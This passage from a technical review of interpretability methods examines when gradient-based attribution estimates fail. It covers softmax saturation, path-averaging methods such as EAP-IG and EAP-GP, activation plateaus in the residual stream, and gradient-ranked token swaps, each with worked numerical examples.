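where αₖ is the clean weight on key k and αₖ′ is the recomputed one. In the two-key example, the difference for the first key is the true −0.995, where the ordinary estimate would have used −0.03.

Keys take more computation because every later position attends to the same key. Recomputing the whole softmax for every pair of key and query would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one key's score keeps the ratios among the other weights the same. The new log-odds of the changed weight are its old log-odds plus the change in score, and the other weights are all scaled by the same factor so that the total remains 1. In the example, the log-odds start at 6 and the score changes by −12, so the new log-odds are −6 and the new weight is 0.0025. This method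 takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, as ordinary attention does. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the softmax correction on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a counterfactual that asks for Beijing's. They ranked every query, key, value and head output at every position by true effect and by estimated effect, then compared the rankings. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, and many of these had large changes in attention weight, as saturation would predict. The softmax correction removed most of these misses. It accounted for more of the improvement than the other change in AtP*, which deals with effects that cancel. They plot one ranking against the other but don't report how many components were recovered. They recommend using the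 softmax correction alone for attention components when averaging over many prompts.

The correction applies only to the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If a head in layer 3 changes a query in layer 10, the estimate for the layer 3 head still uses the slope of the layer 10 softmax, even if that softmax is saturated. Estimating effects edge by edge helps, because an edge can end at that query. For edges that end at MLP neurons, Kramár and colleagues propose a similar fix that recomputes the activation function and takes the slope from the neuron's output onwards.

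### Averaging along a path: EAP-IG

Another remedy is to sample derivatives at several points between the two inputs, in the hope that some fall outside the flat stretch. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this to edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues had tested on connections (edges) between components. The new method, EAP-IG, runs the network on five blends of the two inputs' token embeddings, each in a different proportion. It averages the derivatives with respect to the input of the component where the edge ends, and multiplies the average by the shift in the edge's activation. In theory, EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP. It also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because the derivative of KL divergence is zero on the clean input but not on the blends.

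Hanna and colleagues judged the scores by the circuits those scores produced. A circuit is a small set of edges that supposedly carries out a task. To test one, they replaced the activations on all edges outside it with counterfactual values and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. This measure, called faithfulness, is 1 when the circuit performs like the whole model and 0 when it performs like the model on counterfactual inputs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and they looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of them.

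Averaging helped most on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Circuits fail without the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP scored too low and EAP-IG scored high. On naming the country for a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size, and on Greater-Than by about 0.1. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits built from real patches soon passed 0.8.

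EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP even though its estimates were not consistently better. On every task, its scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP's did. But its average error was not reliably smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the patching ranking than EAP's did. Its agreement was generally better only among the top 50 or so edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG correctly scores the edges critical to performance, which matters more for a circuit than ranking thousands of small effects correctly.

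### Steering around flat regions: EAP-GP

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, for one edge on IOI, the derivative was close to zero over the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path, so some of the five samples contributed almost nothing. Their method instead uses the model's output to choose the path. It starts at the clean activation and takes five steps, each in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the counterfactual activation. It then averages the derivatives and multiplies the average by the same shift as before.

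The table gives the faithfulness, as a percentage, of circuits that keep about 2.5% of the edges. Each cell lists the results for EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, in that order.

| Task | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 56.9 / 62.5 / 80.1 | 62.4 / 69.5 / 72.9 | 82.3 / 81.3 / 83.0 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9 / 84.6 / 96.1 | 96.2 / 98.8 / 98.4 | 97.5 / 99.0 / 98.6 |
| Gender bias | 90.1 / 91.0 / 91.1 | 88.7 / 91.4 / 92.9 | 99.7 / 100 / 100 |
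| Capitals and countries | 60.5 / 91.6 / 93.7 | 75.5 / 84.2 / 87.4 | 80.7 / 89.3 / 92.4 |
| Naming a category | 45.6 / 55.6 / 67.2 | 61.1 / 69.9 / 79.6 | 86.5 / 88.7 / 93.6 |
| Greater-Than | 96.4 / 99.5 / 99.0 | 91.6 / 94.0 / 97.9 | 98.5 / 98.6 / 99.1 |

The gain of almost 18 points on IOI in GPT-2 small depends on the circuit size. With 1.9% of the edges instead of 2.5%, EAP-GP leads EAP-IG by only 0.1 points. In GPT-2 XL all three methods are within two points of each other on IOI. The category task, where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a word like "gems", shows the most consistent improvement across the three models. EAP-GP is also slower, taking 232 seconds for IOI on GPT-2 small, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

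An accurate average slope has to include the flat regions, where the output barely changes. Leaving them out makes the average too high. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), sampling only the steep part, at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, gives an average slope of 2.33. The estimated effect of moving x from 1 to 0 is then −2.33, while the true effect is −0.993. A path integral would correct for uneven sampling by weighting each slope by the distance the path covers at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies an unweighted average by the whole straight-line shift. Its steps also all have the same fixed length, and the update rule doesn't ensure that five of them end at the counterfactual activation.

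EAP-GP therefore doesn't approximate the path integral. If it did, more sample points should make the approximation more accurate, but Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness. They suggest that the path becomes erratic near the counterfactual activation. The reason to use EAP-GP is that it often finds better circuits, but an edge's score isn't guaranteed to be close to the effect of patching that edge.

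*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP among its stable methods and cautions that gradient methods rely on a local linear approximation.

### What the choice of path leaves open

The two earlier examples show how much a method's result depends on where it takes the slope. Each row gives the slope, or the average of several slopes, multiplied by the full shift.

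| Where the slope comes from | f(x), with x going from 1 to 0 | Attention weight, with the gap going from 6 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| The clean value | −0.034 | −0.030 |
| The midpoint | −0.410 | −3.000 |
| Both ends, averaged | −2.517 | −0.030 |
| Five points, spaced as in EAP-IG | −0.578 | −0.984 |
| The whole line (true effect) | −0.993 | −0.995 |

The midpoint is a sensible place to take the derivative for small shifts. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it because the quadratic error cancels, leaving an error that shrinks with the cube of the shift. For a large shift across a steep region, the midpoint estimate can be impossibly large. In the attention example it is −3, but an attention weight can't change by more than 1. Averaging the derivatives at the two ends also fails in this example, because both ends are flat.

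Yet averaging the derivatives at the two ends works well in practice. Hanna and colleagues used it as a baseline, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement. Saturation at both ends can make this method fail, but it apparently affected too few important edges in GPT-2 small to harm most of the circuits.

A more basic problem is that EAP-IG blends the whole input, while a path integral recovers a patching effect only if a single component changes. Suppose a head contributes αv to the metric, where v is the value it reads from the first key and the second key contributes nothing. From the clean to the counterfactual input, the score gap changes from 6 to −6 and v from 1 to −1. Patching the score gap alone changes the output by −0.995.

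If the gap and v move together in a straight line, the attention weight changes most around the middle of the path, where v passes through zero. The slope with respect to the gap is positive before the middle and negative after it, and the two halves cancel exactly. The path integral, which is designed to fix false zeros, therefore assigns the gap an effect of 0, even though patching the gap changes the output by almost 1. Approximating the integral at five points with EAP-IG's spacing gives −0.006. The softmax correction in AtP* gives the exact answer here, −0.995, because it keeps v at its clean value.

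The split between the gap and v depends on which changes first, as with the query and key in the product example. If the gap changes first, its share is −0.995. If v changes first, the gap's share is +0.995, because lowering the weight on a negative value raises the output.

Methods also differ in how they construct a "straight" path inside a network. Hanna and colleagues compared their blended embeddings with a method from Marks and colleagues that blends activations one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer method produced circuits about as good but took longer, because the number of runs grows with the model's depth. A version by Miller and colleagues blends the activations of all layers at once, and it did worse on every task except IOI.

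The result of integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. For f at x = 1, it is 0.993 with a baseline of 0, 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5, and −0.007 with a baseline of 2. These values differ because replacing x with each baseline has a different effect, not because the method is in error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the baseline, or reference point, and the path among five choices that define attribution methods, and argue that no such method is free of assumptions. When the goal is to measure the effect of a particular patch, the patch determines both the baseline and the path.

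### Setting the saturation by hand

Attribution methods are hard to check on a trained network because nobody knows beforehand which inputs it relies on. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is an older type of language network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running record in a set of numbers called the cell state. Hao chose every weight, and so knew the correct explanation in advance and could adjust the degree of saturation.

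One network detects whether a string of the letters a to d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other letters allowed between the two letters of a pair. It uses the cell state as a set of counters, and each relevant letter adds tanh(u) to a counter. At u = 0.7, the increment is 0.604 and the slope of tanh is 0.63. At u = 8, the increment is within a millionth of 1 and the slope is below a millionth. The network counts correctly in both cases, so raising u shrinks the derivative to nearly zero without changing what the network does.

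Hao applied several methods to the string "accb", where the a and the b determine the answer. Gradient times input, which is the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation with its sign reversed, gave zero for every letter at u = 8. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64, so averaging along a path helps with saturation.

But integrated gradients gave visibly different scores for the networks with u = 8, 16 and 64, although these networks have almost identical increments and classify every string the same way. This is probably because the method runs the networks on fractional letters, which never occur in the task and to which the networks respond differently. Given a tenth of a letter, the network with u = 8 adds 0.66 to a counter, while the one with u = 64 adds 1.00.

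Another of Hao's networks predicts which closing bracket should come next in a sequence of round and square brackets. It multiplies its input by a very large constant before applying tanh. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all gave zero for every bracket. Exact integrated gradients scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so they cannot all be zero when those outputs differ. The output probably changes over such a short stretch of the path from baseline to input that none of the sampled points landed there.

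Saturation also causes problems for LRP, the technique behind relevance patching. Hao tested LRP on a network that compares the number of a's with the number of b's by counting up and down. When the gates that control the counter are fully saturated, the counter returns to zero after equal numbers of a's and b's, and LRP gives every letter up to that point a score of zero. With the gates at 0.982, where 1 is fully open, this happened in 0.2% of test strings and the network was 90.1% accurate. With the gates within 0.00001 of 1, it happened in 99.8% of strings and the network was 100% accurate.

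Hao also compared the methods by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter until none of the four letter pairs remained. On the counting network, integrated gradients required deleting 47.5% of the string on average, close to the best possible 42.7%. Zeroing one letter at a time required 61.8%, and gradient times input 65.7%. Hao then repeated the test on a network that solves the same task by stepping through a list of states instead of counting. Zeroing one letter at a time required 52.6%, but integrated gradients required 94.9%, about the same as deleting letters at random.

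## Thresholds: small changes do nothing and larger ones do a great deal

A component's derivative can also be near zero because the component has not reached the threshold at which the output starts to respond. Removing the component or changing it slightly then has little effect, but a change large enough to cross the threshold alters the output. This differs from saturation, where the output has already responded and removing the component reverses that response.

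### Both errors on one curve

A steep sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), has a threshold at 0.5. It rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 and is almost flat elsewhere. Its derivative is 5 at x = 0.5 and 0.0009 at both x = 0 and x = 1.

| x moves from | to | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0009 | 1.000 |
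| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0009 | −1.000 |

Doubling the move from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the estimate but multiplies the true change by 49. Starting at the threshold causes the opposite error. The estimate of 2.5 is five times the true change, and f can't change by more than 1. The last row shows ordinary saturation.

Zero ablation can't detect the component when x = 0, because its value is already zero. Patching detects it only if the counterfactual input pushes x past 0.5. Thresholds also make effects non-additive. If two components each raise x by 0.3, each has an effect of 0.018 alone, but their combined effect is 0.88.

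Zhang and Wang's reliability score detects the error at x = 0, where the score is 10, but misses the one at x = 0.5. The score is zero there because the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards, so its curvature is zero.

### Flat regions in the residual stream

Language models respond similarly to changes in the residual stream. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the stream at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. They called the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

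Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between two real activations instead. They chose two prompts that differ only in the last token and recorded the residual stream activations A and B at that token after the first layer. They ran the first prompt repeatedly, replacing A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value.

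Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar prompts often share one. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the regions.

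Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They replaced every MLP output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that the MLPs could no longer respond to the change, and the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. Saturation of the attention softmax was therefore not the main cause here, although it can produce a plateau. Each additional layer between the interpolation and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper.

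They also computed the derivatives of each MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs. Their overall size was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Along a circle through two real activations, the output changed slowly near each one and faster in between. Synthetic vectors with realistic statistics usually had no such region of faster change between them.

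A derivative at a real activation is therefore likely to understate the effect of a change large enough to cross a boundary. This may partly explain why Zhang and Wang found larger errors for replacing the whole stream than for patching a single head, which may be too small a change to reach a boundary. A direct test would compare the errors for prompt pairs on opposite sides of a boundary with those for pairs in the same region.

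### Do the plateaus reflect error correction?

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. To compute with these features, the network has to suppress the noise but keep the signal, so it should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

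The early evidence for this was weak. Heimersheim and Mendel found that rotating an activation towards another real activation broke the plateau sooner than rotating it towards a random one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference, with the sharpest change at an average distance of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random ones. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that such comparisons depend on the choice of random baseline. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report that baseline effects might largely explain its result on directions.

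Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a stricter test. They perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of 30 short prompts, using the rotation

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u,

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to a. The length of the activation stays the same, so it can't explain the response. They measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer and took the median over prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

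They then rotated towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions, in the proportions cos φ and sin φ. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the breaking angles for the two pure directions, the breaking angle θ for a mixture defines an exponent p:

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and a mixture of directions needs no extra distance to leave the plateau after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. As p grows, the boundary approaches a rectangle, where each direction has its own threshold and a push along one doesn't reduce the push needed along the other. An equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction to leave the plateau. The mixture must go 5% further at p = 2.3, 12% further at p = 3, and at most 41% further however large p is.

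| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Found by maximising the downstream change | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average difference between random activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Largest variance in activations (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The control in the fourth row is the most demanding because its direction is also an average of differences between real activations, but those differences don't share a concept.

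The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The average p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across different layers, thresholds and measures of the response. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from 2.4 to 2.0.

A p above 2 means a mixture needs a larger push than the pure directions, relative to their individual sensitivities. A quadratic response can't favour feature directions as superposition requires, because it has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions. The measured advantage is small, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidates only approximate the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of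 about 0.8 to them.

The exponent p doesn't identify features on its own, because preliminary searches for directions with a high p turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. It also doesn't establish that the network corrects errors, since plateaus could come from a general robustness learned in training, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where natural ones lie.

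The mixtures add the two directions but never subtract one from the other. If the downstream effects of the two directions partly cancel, even a linear network needs a larger push along their sum and a smaller one along their difference. A cosine of about −0.09 between the effects would be enough to give p = 2.3. But to explain the median, the effects would have to partly cancel in most pairs, which would be odd when the sign of a direction such as gender or tense is arbitrary. Repeating the test with one direction reversed would show whether cancellation explains the result.

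### Large slopes with little effect

When the slope fluctuates, the derivative can also be large even though a finite change has a small effect. For example, if g(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), moving x from 0 to 1 changes g by 0.95, but the slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = π/100. The sine term shifts the value of g by at most 0.1 but changes its slope by as much as 10.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar the gradients at two different inputs are in randomly initialised ReLU networks. Without skip connections, the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. After 24 layers it is below one in ten million, and a plot of the gradient against the input looks like white noise.

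Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow the decay. With suitable normalisation, the correlation falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. A transformer's residual stream is a series of skip connections, so shattering should be less severe there, although the theorem doesn't cover transformers. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training.

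Trained networks still have some of this noise. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed an image so slightly that people could not see the difference and the classifier still labelled it correctly. The derivative with respect to a single pixel nevertheless varied substantially as they changed the image. To reduce this noise, their SmoothGrad method averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added.

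For g at x = 0, averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 1.0, close to the true change per unit. Noise of 0.01 gives 7.1 because it is too small to cover a whole ripple. Averaging can also reveal a threshold if the noise is large enough to reach past it. For the steep sigmoid at x = 0, noise of 0.5 gives an average slope of 0.48, but noise of 0.1 gives less than 0.01. The noise level determines the size of change that the result describes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that researchers usually set the noise level by hand or with a rule of thumb.

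Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and found them clearer with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a quantitative test. The researchers replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with an average value, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, replacing those pixels should remove the useful information and make accuracy fall sharply.

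Retraining matters because altered images can confuse a classifier even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Replacing a random 90% of pixels reduced the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier reached 64%. In this test, ordinary SmoothGrad used 15 gradient estimates but did worse than a single one. Two variants did much better than a random ranking. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

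These variants may rank pixels well without estimating the effect of changing them. For g with wide noise, the average squared slope is about 51, of which 50 comes from the ripples and 1 from the overall trend. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Seo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives rather than the gradient.

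Most of this evidence concerns image pixels. For language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noisy gradients for attribution patching's poor results, but smooth curvature could equally cause a low correlation with patching. For a specific patch, sampling slopes along the path to a′ is better targeted than adding noise in every direction, because random noise rarely points towards a′.

### Hard switches

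A ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, however close they are to zero. If a neuron's input is −0.1 and a patch raises it by 1, the linear estimate of the change in output is 0, but the output rises by 0.9. If the input is 0.1 and a patch lowers it by 1, the estimate is −1, but the output falls by only 0.1.

A deep network has so many of these switches that a single one rarely matters. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts, though the output made only one visible jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that neurons in GPT-2 Large switch on or off more densely at a plateau's boundary, so the jump may come from many small switches in the same place.

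*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) proposes softening hard gates during the backward pass, which avoids the repeated runs that SmoothGrad needs. The result is not the derivative of the original network, so researchers still have to compare it with real interventions.

A path integral can account for the kink in a ReLU, but not for a jump in output. A top-k sparse autoencoder computes a score for each feature, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 2 and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. Raising the third score to 3.1 changes that feature's output from 0 to 3.1 and the second feature's from 3 to 0. The derivatives at the original scores predict no change in either output. Even an exact path integral gives a change of only 0.1 for the third feature and 0 for the second, because it adds up slopes and leaves out the jump. Patching the features' outputs after the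 selection avoids this problem, but it measures only the effect of those outputs and doesn't show what caused the autoencoder to select those features.

The choice of the next word is another hard switch. If a model always outputs its most likely token, a metric that is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John" has a derivative of zero everywhere except at a tie, where the derivative doesn't exist. The logit difference avoids this problem, but the answer changes only when the difference crosses zero. Starting from the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, a patch with an effect of −3 leaves "Mary" ahead, while one with an effect of −4 makes the model answer "John".

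Finlayson and colleagues observed such switches when they pushed activations from English text towards Chinese. The most likely token remained English within the first flat region and became Chinese in the second. They then sized each push to land at the flattest point of the second region. On ordinary web text, this method left 6.6% of tokens non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed size.

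A switch at one position can also determine the whole response, because each token the model generates becomes input for the next. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed its activations into the region associated with refusals at only the first position of the response. The model refused to answer, and its activations at later positions fell in the refusal region without a further push.

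## Discrete tokens: using a derivative to predict the effect of swapping a word

Linear estimates become more accurate as changes shrink, but a word in a prompt can't be changed by a small amount the way a neuron's activation can. The model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, so the only possible change is from one row to another. The metric still has a gradient with respect to the embedding, because the rest of the network accepts any vector, and researchers use this gradient to predict the effect of replacing the word with another.

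The points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word, but models don't necessarily treat them as nonsense. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depended on the proportions. The gradient therefore describes how the network really behaves, but at inputs that no text can produce.

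### The one-hot derivative

To take a derivative with respect to the choice of token, write the token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's row. The derivative of M with respect to the entry for token w is E_wᵀ∇M, where E_w is the embedding of w and ∇M is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing token v by w lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated effect is

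Δ ≈ (E_w − E_v)ᵀ∇M.

This is the attribution-patching formula with E_w − E_v as the shift. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to find single-character changes that alter a news classifier's output. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every replacement at every position. Measuring the same effects exactly would take about five million forward passes for a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000.

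A change that looks small to a reader can greatly alter how a network represents a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words closest to it in the classifier's internal representation became "moral" and "coral".

A two-dimensional example shows how the estimate can rank replacements wrongly. Suppose v has the embedding (1, 1) and the metric is M(x, y) = 4x − x² + y. At v, M is 4 and its gradient is (2, 1).

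| Replacement | Embedding | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (3, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| Word B | (1.5, 1.5) | +1.5 | +1.25 |

The estimate ranks A far above B, but swapping in A has no effect. On the line from v to A, the metric rises by 1 up to the midpoint and then falls back to its starting value. The gradient correctly indicates an increase in that direction, but no word lies at the point where the increase occurs.

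The second-order correction would be exact here, but every candidate word needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes longer than running the swap.

### Gradient ranks in Gemma 2 2B

Feature visualisation searches for an input that activates a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible, to show what that part responds to. In image models, researchers can follow the gradient and adjust every pixel a little, an approach that *ContextBench* (2025) traces to work from 2015 and 2017. In text, they have to swap tokens instead. A common procedure is to rank the possible replacements by the one-hot estimate, sample some from the top of the ranking, run the model on each and keep the best.

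In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how informative that ranking is. For each of 50 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, they took saved prompts from the most and least successful earlier searches. They then generated 128 new swaps, half from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and half from the model's own predictions of which token would fit. They recorded the gradient rank of each swap that increased the feature's activation.

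Within the top 1,024, a token near the bottom of the group was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. The best ranks still contributed a disproportionate share of the total increase, because they occasionally contained a very good swap. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens helped more often.

These results are compatible because the top 1,024 tokens are only about 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000. Suppose each token's true effect equals its estimate plus an independent error, and that estimates and errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between estimates and true effects is then 0.71 across the vocabulary. The top 0.4% of tokens by estimate have an average true effect of about 3, compared with 0 for all tokens, so filtering by the estimate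 helps a lot. Within that group, however, the standard deviation of the estimates is only 0.29, while that of the errors is still 1. The correlation therefore drops to 0.28, and the ordering within the group is mostly noise.

Real errors are probably worse than this among the top-ranked words. The estimate grows with the length of the shift, so words with distant embeddings tend to get the largest estimates, as word A does in the example. The linear approximation is also least accurate for these words.

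The filter also consistently misses some good swaps. Many of the helpful swaps from the model's own predictions had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Cardoso and colleagues' search method therefore mixes gradient-ranked swaps with swaps from the model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than the purely gradient-guided search on 70.4% of 486 features. The method also starts from better prompts, so the mixture may not account for all of the improvement.

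### Shorter jumps and paths through real words

Considering only nearby embeddings can reduce the error. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this to audit models for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat on request, often because they rarely occur in its training data. It measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, using entropy, when the model should repeat the token. Starting from one token, it estimates the entropy for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy.

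Across ten models, the method found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it checked, compared with 554 for the better of two earlier methods. Searching the whole vocabulary at each step found far fewer, and larger neighbourhoods generally did worse too. Wu and colleagues attribute this to linear estimates being more accurate over short distances. However, earlier research found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so staying close to the last one might work even if the estimates were useless. Choosing neighbours at random would separate the two explanations.

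Integrated gradients handles large input changes by adding up gradients along a path between the two inputs. For text, this path is usually a straight line from a padding token's embedding to the actual word's. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the part of this line far from real inputs distorts the method's scores for language models.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight path between the baseline and the input word with one that passes closer to real words. At each step, the method (DIG) picks a neighbouring word, then adjusts its embedding so that every coordinate keeps moving in one direction between the input word and the baseline. It multiplies the slope at each point by the step taken there and adds up the results.

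They tested DIG on DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. DIG reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.227. Replacing the 20% of words DIG scored highest with padding lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for ordinary integrated gradients. DIG did better on eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

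Which words the path passes near may matter less than DIG's design suggests. On full-length IMDB reviews, ordinary integrated gradients gave a drop of 0.45 and the best version of DIG gave 0.88, but anchor words drawn at random from the vocabulary gave 0.83. Closeness to real words also correlated only weakly with better scores (0.32 on average).

A bent path also makes the integral harder to approximate. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that DIG's scores missed the total that completeness requires by a median of 33% for DistilBERT on the short reviews and 110% for BERT on IMDB. Their successor method, which spaces points evenly along the straight line and then moves each one towards a nearby word, reduced these errors to 25% and 15%. DistilBERT's drop in log-probability on the short reviews rose from 1.23 to 1.65. They also changed the baseline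 from the padding token to the mask token, so the new path may not explain the whole improvement.

The mask token is a sensible baseline for models that learn by filling in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason in a diffusion language model, where training has made the mask represent missing information. Models that only predict the next token have no trained equivalent. Even the diffusion model is trained only on the mask and real tokens, which are the two ends of the path, and not on the blends between them.

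### Deleting, masking and replacing

Running the model on the changed text measures the effect of that change exactly, but the effect of removing a word depends on how it is removed. Deleting the word moves every later token to an earlier position and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Masking it keeps the positions but inserts a marker that many models never saw in training. Replacing it with another word keeps the text natural but adds the new word's meaning. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in model outputs, masks words that reveal a person's identity because swapping in another identity would introduce a new attribute. If the original term takes three tokens, COFT inserts three markers so the rest of the text stays aligned.

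The one-hot estimate applies directly to masking and replacement. Deleting a character moves every later character back one position, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat deletion as a series of swaps, one at each position where the character changes. Deleting the third letter of a ten-letter word can take eight swaps, and the estimate adds up the errors from each swap.

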